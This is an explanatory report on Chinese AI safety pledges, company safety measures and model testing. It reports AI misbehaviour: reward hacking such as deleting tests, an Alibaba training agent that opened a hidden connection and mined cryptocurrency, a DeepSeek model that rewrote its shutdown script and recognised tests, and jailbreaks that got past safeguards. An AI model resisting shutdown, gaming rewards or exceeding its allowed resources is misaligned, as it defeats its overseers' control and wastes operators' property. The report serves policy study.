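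The founders include Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, Douyin, Huawei and Baidu, the phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, and security firms such as Qi An Xin. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of the 20, none of them a model start-up such as DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax. This membership suits a pledge about connecting agents, because phone makers and large platforms control the devices and apps that agents use.

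The convention carries out a task the government set in the May 2026 joint opinions on agents, to "strengthen industry self-discipline". Some of what it covers is also due to become compulsory under the planned mandatory standard on agent applications, which Xinhua describes as a future legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. Companies that start monitoring their agents and building emergency cut-offs now may have less to change when that standard takes effect.

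### Who runs the pledges

CAICT has been involved in every Chinese pledge since 2024 whose organisers are described above, though not always as the leader. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the AIIA's secretary-general. The institute led the work on the 2025 framework, its chief engineer explained the privacy convention, and it is one of the founders of the November 2026 convention. CAICT helps write the promises, and it also collects the companies' reports on them and tests some of their models.

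CnAISDA is even further from being an industry body, because none of its founding members is a company. There are eight:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- **State-backed laboratories:** Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
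- **Think tanks under MIIT:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Its Chinese name uses the word for "network", which describes it better than the "association" in its English name. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a coalition whose main function is to represent China in international discussions. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, so it could hardly have checked 17 companies' promises without relying on its members.

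The network's exact relationship with the government is unclear, but an official from the planning commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs it. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Two other leaders, Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, also help lead WG9, so they are well placed to propose a standard on the same subject if they decide a voluntary promise is not enough.

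### Joining, leaving and breaking a promise

New companies can join most of these pledges. The AIIA calls its 17 signatories the "first" companies to sign and sets no conditions, such as a minimum size or a safety test, for others to join. The founders of the November 2026 convention have invited anyone who works with agents to take part. Open entry helps a pledge spread, but it also means a signature doesn't prove that a company was safe when it signed.

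Neither the 2024 commitments nor the 2025 framework has a procedure for deciding whether a company has broken its promises, or for expelling one that has. In both, the companies accept oversight by "all stakeholders", but neither defines who these are or what they can demand. The founders of the November convention also promised to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. A journalist who discovers that a signatory released a model without testing it can publish the story, but can't file a complaint that would lead to a ruling.

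*AI Safety in China* noted that the 2024 commitments had no binding enforcement, but took CAICT's follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious about them. Singer adds that MIIT's backing gives the promises particular weight in China. A company that ignored a request from CAICT might worry about its standing with MIIT. Such pressure would mostly be private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it works.

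The law provides only limited means of enforcing these pledges. They are not technical standards, so signing a pledge does not create the liability that publicly declaring a standard does, and promises such as "appropriate" safety measures would be hard to enforce in court. Agencies can punish a signatory if its conduct also breaks a binding rule, as a leak of users' medical records might, but they could do that even if the company had not signed.

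## What do companies do beyond what the law requires?

In 2026 several Chinese developers took safety measures that no Chinese rule required. Zhipu delayed publishing a model that was good at hacking, Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, and ByteDance set up a department for severe risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published research on problems they encountered while training models. None of the five appears to have published a policy that defines in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release.

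| Company | What it announced | What it has documented |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Two weeks of extra safety work before publishing GLM-5.3; new safeguards | Hacking scores, test methods and licence terms, but not the results of the safety work |
| Moonshot | Removal of cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | One internal test, with and without the removal |
| ByteDance | A department for alignment and severe risks; ten research jobs | Little beyond the department's purpose and structure |
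| DeepSeek | No comparable announcement | Methods to stop models gaming their rewards; safety tests of its R1 model |
| Alibaba | No comparable announcement | An incident during training, a red-teaming method and downloadable content filters |

### Why Zhipu held back GLM-5.3

Zhipu (Z.ai) presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026).

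Zhipu partly intended the model's hacking ability. Axios reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company calls the ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. Both can be true if Zhipu wanted a model that finds flaws and was surprised by how well it could also exploit them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the model scored 84.5%, up only from 77.2% for the previous model. On ExploitGym, which requires working attacks, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within the longer time limit, up from 39.

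Zhipu also tested the model on real software with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. Axios describes more than 1,000 of these as critical or high severity, but ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 as medium to high. Zhipu listed the vulnerabilities in a public ledger and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

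These exercises measured how well the model finds flaws. They are little evidence of whether it would refuse to help a criminal use them.

### Access and safeguards before the release

During the delay, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Axios describes this as the only access under the programme, but eWeek reports that Zhipu restricted the sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. If eWeek is right, other customers may have been able to use the rest of the model.

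Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu gave this description at the model's launch, so it doesn't cover what changed during the following two weeks. The model card doesn't cover this either, although it details how Zhipu ran its coding and hacking tests.

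Zhipu had also set the length of the delay before finishing the work, although a developer that takes its tests seriously might find that it needs longer. It kept to its schedule and announced the release of the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The Italian technology firm noze gives the date as 25 August, perhaps because the files appeared online before the announcement.

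### The licence, and what control remained

The licence lets anyone use, modify and sell GLM-5.3, with one condition. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, must pass a Zhipu security review before any commercial use. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the condition exempts companies that build the model into a finished product or only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else.

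A review of large cloud providers could help, because one of them might serve millions of users. But without any review, a small hosting company can offer the model and a criminal can run it on rented servers. The revenue threshold covers the firms most able to compete with Zhipu's own paid service, so the clause may also have a commercial purpose. The clause doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Zhipu released under the standard MIT licence. By 2 September, users had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times.

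Publishing the weights weakened each of the protections:

| Protection | On Zhipu's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | Zhipu can block the request | Works only if the user installs a similar filter |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Zhipu can stop a suspicious task or close an account | Zhipu cannot see what the user does |
| Training to refuse malicious tasks | Works unless someone tricks the model | Remains at first, but further training can remove it |
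| Security review in the licence | Not needed | Covers only very large hosting companies |

Zhipu acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model, Axios reports. The refusals built into the weights also seem weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that gave only trusted defenders access to its own first model of this kind.

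The delay therefore helped temporarily by giving software maintainers two weeks to fix some of the flaws Zhipu had reported before everyone could use the model to look for more. Two weeks is a short time for the maintainers of 269 projects, and many users install updates late.

Zhipu also falls short of its Seoul promise to set risk thresholds in advance. With GLM-5.3, it recognised a severe risk and took precautions, but the public could not compare the result with any threshold.

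### Moonshot removes hacking from the training data

Moonshot used a different method two months later. Reuters reported that the company had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

The company removed cybersecurity data from both the texts and the trial-and-error exercises used to train the model. It hoped to preserve the model's programming ability while making it worse at finding and exploiting flaws. In an internal test of those skills, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without the limits, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the limits doubled the failure rate. The restricted model was still better at cyberattacks than the previous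 Kimi.

This method suits open-weight models better than a filter on the company's servers, because the user downloads a model that never learned some of the material. Someone with suitable data can still teach it that material, but doing so takes more work than switching off a filter. The method is weaker against hacking, because general programming skill already provides much of the ability needed.

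Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would raise the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. This is close to a release threshold, but one set relative to other models. It permits any level of danger that another model has already reached, so it becomes laxer whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model.

Outside tests in December were less reassuring than the internal score. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks and refused none of the institute's cyber tasks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Moonshot may well have made the model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but it was still capable, and because it refused none of the tasks, an attacker didn't have to get around any safeguards.

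### ByteDance's new department

In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as its research lab Seed and its video app Douyin (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). In October Seed set up its own department, called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to an internal email reported by the Chinese outlet The Paper (TechNode, *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department*, 2026).

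The second department's tasks are to keep models' behaviour in line with human intentions and safety limits, make agents safer, and guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Caixin reports. The last task goes beyond what a company must do to file a chatbot with regulators.

DoNews' *字节跳动Seed成立国内首个AI安全与对齐部门* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that ByteDance Seed's AI safety and alignment department absorbed an existing "Responsible AI" team and part of another team, and that its head reports to the head of Seed. If so, ByteDance formed the department partly from staff it already had. But it also began a worldwide search for ten researchers and promised long-term investment, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

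According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, the news outlet The Paper called Seed the first frontier AI lab in China to establish a department for advanced AI risks. ByteDance's cloud business and 16 other companies had promised specialist safety teams in December 2024, but a team that screens content or prepares filings would satisfy that pledge, so Seed could still be the first.

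It is too early to judge ByteDance's department by its results. Evidence that it matters would include published tests of models' weapons knowledge, or a launch that ByteDance postponed because of the department's findings. The reporting line could be an obstacle, because the person who receives the department's warnings is also responsible for finishing Seed's models.

### What DeepSeek and Alibaba have published

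DeepSeek's most relevant work is on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's measures against this behavior in agents.

The company had described an earlier version of the problem in its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025. When training R1 on mathematics and programming, DeepSeek checked the model's answers with fixed rules, for instance by comparing them with known solutions or running the code. It did not use a second neural network to score these tasks because R1 might learn to exploit that network's errors. For general helpfulness, where no fixed rule works, it did use such a network, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, after finding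 that longer use led to reward hacking.

This practice is documented, so other developers can read the method and try it. Its purpose is partly commercial, because a model that games its training is also a worse product. Fixed rules also help less with agents, which may be able to change the files that the rules check. Zhipu had the same problem when testing GLM-5.3, so it restricted the model's internet access and removed the code's history "to prevent the agent from cheating".

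The *Nature* paper also includes safety tests. DeepSeek rated R1 on its own as moderately safe, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and safer with the filters it uses in its official service. It advised others who run the model to add similar filters.

*Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes a failure during the training of ROME, an agent for programming tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to the agent. ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no one had told it to do either.

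The researchers then built a red-teaming system that plants security problems in realistic agent tasks, and used the results to train the model to behave more safely. The law did not require them to publish such a detailed account of an embarrassing incident, and other developers can learn from it. But the paper covers only one experimental model, so it does not show that Alibaba trains every new Qwen model this way.

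Alibaba also offers free content filters called Qwen3Guard, which sort requests and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. One version checks an answer while the model is still writing it. The filters can help a small company comply with Chinese content rules, so they are only partly a voluntary safety measure.

### The Shanghai framework and its zones

China has a detailed model for the kind of release policy that these companies lack. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider harm to society, and sets out the steps for developers, from identifying a risk to deciding what to do about it.

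The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that would be intolerable, such as a model giving someone the decisive help needed for a mass-casualty attack. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching that point. Together they divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it |
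| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red line | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

Assessors place a model by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and what the model can do. A model that can hack is less dangerous if it runs on the developer's servers for 20 vetted customers than if anyone can download it.

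Zhipu's own warning about GLM-5.3 suggests that the model had passed at least a yellow line for cyberattacks under this framework. The company's access programme for security partners was a form of controlled deployment, but that control ended after two weeks, when Zhipu published the weights. If Zhipu had been applying the framework, it would have needed evidence that the risk had fallen or that the open model was safe enough without restrictions.

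No commercial Chinese developer appears to have adopted the framework as its own policy. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models and has a published framework, but it is a state-backed research institution and faces less pressure to sell its models than Zhipu or Moonshot. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, found no published safety framework at any of the three Chinese companies it assessed.

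### How the Future of Life Institute grades Chinese companies

The institute's AI Safety Index grades leading developers from A to F. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts used 35 indicators in six areas:

- how the company assesses dangerous abilities
- current harms, such as unsafe answers and weak protection against attacks
- its safety framework
- its plans for keeping much more powerful AI under control
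- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- what it tells the public and governments

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- |
| Anthropic, for comparison | C+ | C+ |

Like the Chinese companies, xAI and Meta were near the bottom, with grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control much more powerful AI. The grades predate the GLM-5.3 delay, Moonshot's data removal and ByteDance's department.

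One objection to the index is that it gives companies credit for doing voluntarily what Chinese companies are required to do. An American company might earn credit for a policy on labelling AI images, while a mandatory standard in China already prescribes the size of the label text. A Chinese company may also give the CAC a long safety report that the public never sees, which would make it seem less open than it is with its regulator.

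The institute accepted part of this objection. In the July edition, it noted that China already regulated AI and therefore relied less on self-governance, and that publishing such policies was less common in Chinese corporate culture. In December, it acknowledged that rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some indicators. But it still grades all companies on one scale, so readers who see only the letter grade miss these qualifications.

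The objection is strongest for current harms and accountability to government. It is much weaker for safety frameworks and control of advanced AI, where Chinese rules impose few specific duties that a company could already be meeting.

### Why a company might hold back

Companies mostly seem to do little more than the rules require. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Several people Asia Society spoke to blamed American limits on chip exports, which they said left labs with fewer resources for testing. Those limits may explain why a company runs fewer tests, but they explain less well why it doesn't publish a release policy, which needs hardly any computing power.

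Official signals may explain the recent exceptions. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters revealed in summer 2026 that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. Zhipu announced its delay within weeks, and a company facing a possible ban has good reason to show that it can manage the risk itself. But the ministry may have worried more about giving technology to rivals than about hackers, and no public evidence connects the meeting to Zhipu's decision.

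October's draft export controls are a less likely cause of Moonshot's decision. They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. The ministry published them only eight days before Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, almost certainly too late to change the training data for such a large model. Moonshot could still have seen the policy coming. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* interprets recent official signals as a move towards treating open models differently by tier.

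Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials had not previously seen the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models also bring China goodwill and users abroad. By spring 2026, developers had created more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme had also built on it.

Foreign customers can push a company toward stricter or looser safeguards. A bank or government agency may avoid a supplier whose model has a reputation for helping criminals, and Axios reports that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. But some customers choose Chinese models because they refuse fewer requests. Hugging Face, the American platform that hosts many open models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models' guardrails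 blocked its requests.

Reputation probably mattered to Zhipu, whose shares trade in Hong Kong. The warning about GLM-5.3's hacking ability also advertised the model, and the company published the model's benchmark scores at the same time, but its shares fell by nearly 4% that day. One analyst called the company's finances "completely unsustainable". A company in that position can withstand a two-week delay much more easily than an indefinite one.

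There is less evidence that companies fear being sued. Liability for modified open models is unsettled in China, and licences such as GLM-5.3's follow the MIT text, which disclaims the developer's liability, though courts might not always accept that disclaimer. Until a court holds a developer responsible for what others do with its weights, liability gives companies less reason for restraint than a call from the commerce ministry.

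## Who tests the models, and what have the tests found?

Chinese developers test their own models but rarely publish the results. State institutes have mostly published results on false statements, harmful content and unsafe code, usually without naming the models. Independent groups in China and abroad have focused on severe risks. They have found that leading Chinese models can help with cyberattacks and some biological tasks, and that the models' safeguards often fail against deliberate attacks.

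Only officials who review a filing can keep a service offline because of a bad result.

| Tester | Who chooses the questions | Who sees the results | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, for its filing | The provider, usually following GB/T 45654 | The provider and the CAC | The provider has to improve the service before it can launch |
| Provider, for its own purposes | The provider | The provider, unless it publishes them | Whatever the provider decides |
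| Officials reviewing a filing | The officials or their testers | Officials, who tell the provider what to correct | The service stays offline |
| CAICT | CAICT and its industry partners | The public sees mostly anonymised results | No ban or fine |
| Concordia AI | Concordia AI | Anyone | Bad publicity |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute | Mainly governments and AI companies | No legal effect in China |

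Asia Society says that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing advanced models often have no power to regulate them.

### Companies' tests of their own models

A company that files a public chatbot has to show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable, but the public does not see its safety report. Testing for severe risks and publishing the results are both mostly voluntary.

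SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for only 31 (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

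Companies may have tested many of these models privately. The total also goes back to 2021, when models were much weaker and few developers anywhere published such tests. Even so, only nine results were available by launch, and customers need this information before they choose a model.

Companies have been more willing to describe their methods. In July 2025, 18 companies that had signed the AIIA's safety commitments described a total of 43 practices, including red-teaming methods and emergency procedures, according to CAICT.

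### How CAICT's benchmark works

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark through the AIIA in April 2024, with more than 30 organisations. CAICT says the benchmark has over a million test items covering more than 30 types of safety problem. Testers also use over 20 methods of attack, such as hiding a forbidden request inside a harmless one.

The 2024 version tested whether a model produces unacceptable content, whether it withstands attacks, and whether people can use it safely in applications. Some questions were about more distant dangers, including "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

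CAICT published narrower results in 2025. Its update for the first quarter covered only hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In July it also tested coding models. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, at first concluded that the benchmark had narrowed mostly to hallucinations, but corrected himself after finding the coding tests.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0. Concordia AI describes three additions:

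- **Frontier safety:** deception, loss of control, signs of self-awareness, and misuse in dangerous fields
- **Safety in particular settings:** for example energy, finance and transport
- **New kinds of application:** agents and the platforms that run them

Companies choose whether to register for a batch of CAICT's tests, so those that expect poor results can stay away. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT scheduled the first batch of 2026 for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterward. A certificate may help a company win customers, but it does not replace filing with the CAC.

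The announcement listed five categories, including these tests:

| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| AI's internal safety | Whether coding models are safe |
| Platforms | Whether a platform for developing large models is trustworthy |
| Applications | Whether AI smartphones are safe |
| AI used for security | How well agents automate security testing |
| Infrastructure | How much coding an AI does on its own |

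Some of these tests measure how useful AI is for security work, not how dangerous it is. Concordia AI found that the categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0. It was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results. A company could therefore hold a 2026 CAICT certificate without its model having been tested for deception or help with weapons.

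### What CAICT found

CAICT's most detailed published results are for coding models. In July 2025 it assessed nine open-source models from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable".

The benchmark's coding section has more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages. CAICT built them from pieces of real open-source projects and added malicious instructions using 13 methods of attack. AI Safety in China reports the main rates:

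| What CAICT tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether someone without expertise could get working attack code from a written request | Yes, in 32.7% of attempts |
| Whether the code could do real harm without any changes | Yes, for 9.5% of outputs |
| Whether models refused when testers used advanced attacks | Less than 40% of the time |
| Whether models resisted requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose | 53.7% of the time |

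Most of the code needed further work before it could do harm, which would stop some beginners but not an experienced criminal. The models tested are more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

CAICT named the three companies but anonymised most of the results. A software firm could learn that two of the 15 models were high-risk, but not whether it was using one of them. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it removes much of the commercial pressure to improve.

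The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. Concordia AI reports that these agents rarely generated harmful content but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Content filters do not solve this problem, because an agent may refuse to write a threatening message and still obey an instruction to send a user's private files to a stranger.

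In the 2025 hallucination tests, all 15 models gave false information more than 10% of the time. CAICT puts the rate above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. CAICT and Ant Group also found that about 6% of the reasoning texts DeepSeek's R1 writes before it answers touched on sensitive categories. A filter that checks only the final answer could miss this material.

CAICT also reported that attacks tripled one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output. The increase alone is little help in judging how dangerous the model was, because a rise from 1% to 3% would be much less serious than a rise from 20% to 60%.

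Universities also find problems. ChinAI reports that researchers at Peking University found that a short, harmless phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly. Random characters had the same effect. An attacker could use such prompts to waste a provider's computing power.

### A second benchmark under MIIT

In July 2026, another institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began work on a separate benchmark. On 13 July it invited companies and experts to help build the benchmark, with applications due the next day, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre said that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to support compliance.

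The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will send models large numbers of unusual or hostile inputs, and people will oversee the process. The tests will check for problems including hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

Chen reports that the tests will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654. If the centre is using the same list, its benchmark will mainly help companies prepare for filing and will add little on weapons, deception or loss of control.

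The centre has not announced which companies joined or when the benchmark will be ready, so the benchmark's status in December 2026 is unclear. Companies that help build it will know more about the tests than their competitors. The centre could reduce this advantage by keeping the final questions secret.

MIIT will have two institutes running similar tests if the project succeeds. CAICT itself complains that China has no authoritative, unified system for testing model safety. It says results are hard to compare because institutions have not agreed on methods, datasets or measures. A second benchmark could make this worse unless the two institutes coordinate.

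### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for severe risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against its own risk framework and in 2025 placed all of them in the green or yellow zone, so none had crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates this work and covers cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

The laboratory also helped create PACEbench, a set of simulated cyberattacks. Many older tests give a model one isolated weakness to exploit, but PACEbench includes several computers and working defences, and the model has to work out what to attack. In late 2025 the researchers tested seven leading models. Some could exploit a single weakness, but they did much worse on networks of several computers, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that the models did not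 yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

That conclusion is now out of date, given how well Kimi K3.1 Pro did in the British tests of December 2026.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI tracks severe risks on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it launched in late 2025. The first edition covered four risk areas (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control) in models from 15 developers in China and abroad.

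For each area, a model gets a risk index that reflects both its dangerous abilities and its safeguards, so a very capable model can have a low index if it reliably refuses dangerous requests. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas. The indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell in some areas, including cyberattacks.

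The platform also tracks the highest index any model has reached. In the year before the launch, this record rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry.

By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's report for the first quarter. Developers can reduce misuse fairly directly by training a model to refuse a request for a weapon. Loss of control is harder to prevent this way, since the danger may arise while a model is carrying out an ordinary task.

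Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The increase is much larger than those of 2025, but the new indices may not be directly comparable with the old ones.

A high index has no legal effect in China or elsewhere. It serves mainly as a warning to developers, customers and officials, and it also makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody could have foreseen a problem.

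### The test that DeepSeek commissioned

In November 2026 Concordia AI published a much closer examination of one model, the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. A tester that hopes for more business still has some reason to please its client, but these terms remove the most obvious ways for the client to interfere.

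Such independence is also unusual outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Risk | What Concordia AI found |
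|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model can help people find and exploit weaknesses, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | It beats human baselines on some tests and can help solve laboratory problems |
| Chemistry | It knows a lot, but is not the strongest of the models tested |
| Manipulation | It avoids harmful persuasion more often than its predecessor, but less often than the other models |
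| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but sometimes resists being shut down |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. That is reassuring about how DeepSeek compares with the rest of the industry, but less so about how dangerous its model is in absolute terms, because the best models are becoming more dangerous.

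The model's safeguards were weaker than its abilities would suggest. When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. Downloaded copies of the model do not come with these guardrails.

The shutdown test had a similar result. The model rewrote the shutdown script to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

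Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown figures because the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test. It may behave differently in normal use, where its rate of resistance could be higher or lower. In some other tasks, the model searched for the answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Concordia AI checked its records for such shortcuts and found only a few, but it considers the tendency worth watching.

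### Tests by foreign groups

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the best-known government tests outside China. It has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It chooses its own tasks and has mainly shared the results with governments and AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups cyberattack tasks into four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert.

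The institute's December findings on Kimi K3.1 Pro were unusually useful to outsiders because it named the model and published a comparison with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights, but British agencies and companies could use the findings to improve their defences.

American policy researchers want their government to publish such findings faster. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department assess every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The assessment would cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent working for someone else. CNAS presents Chinese AI as a threat to American security, so it has a policy interest in the results, but other laboratories could repeat the tests it proposes.

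Private companies also test models. Anthropic, for example, tested GLM-5.3, a model from its competitor Zhipu. The security company Gray Swan reports on 78 models from various developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It writes its own questions and keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them. It publishes every result under the model's name, which CAICT usually doesn't do.

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies rather than models. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey for the index's summer 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so their grades depend largely on public information.

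### Do Chinese and foreign tests measure the same thing?

CAICT observed in 2025 that foreign tests tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focused more on whether models complied with China's laws, policies and values. A model can easily do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, for example if it refuses to insult a national hero but helps a user break into a hospital's network.

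The results are easier to compare when they answer a similar question:

| Question | Result from China | Result from abroad | Is it the same measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can models help with cyberattacks? | CAICT: people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts | AI Security Institute: Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks | No. CAICT tested writing code, while the British institute tested carrying out attacks |
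| Do models refuse malicious cyber tasks? | CAICT: coding models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time | AI Security Institute: Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none | Partly. Both counted refusals, but for different models and tasks |
| Do safeguards survive attacks? | Concordia AI: DeepSeek's safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points | Anthropic: simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time | Partly. One result is a fall in a score and the other is a success rate |
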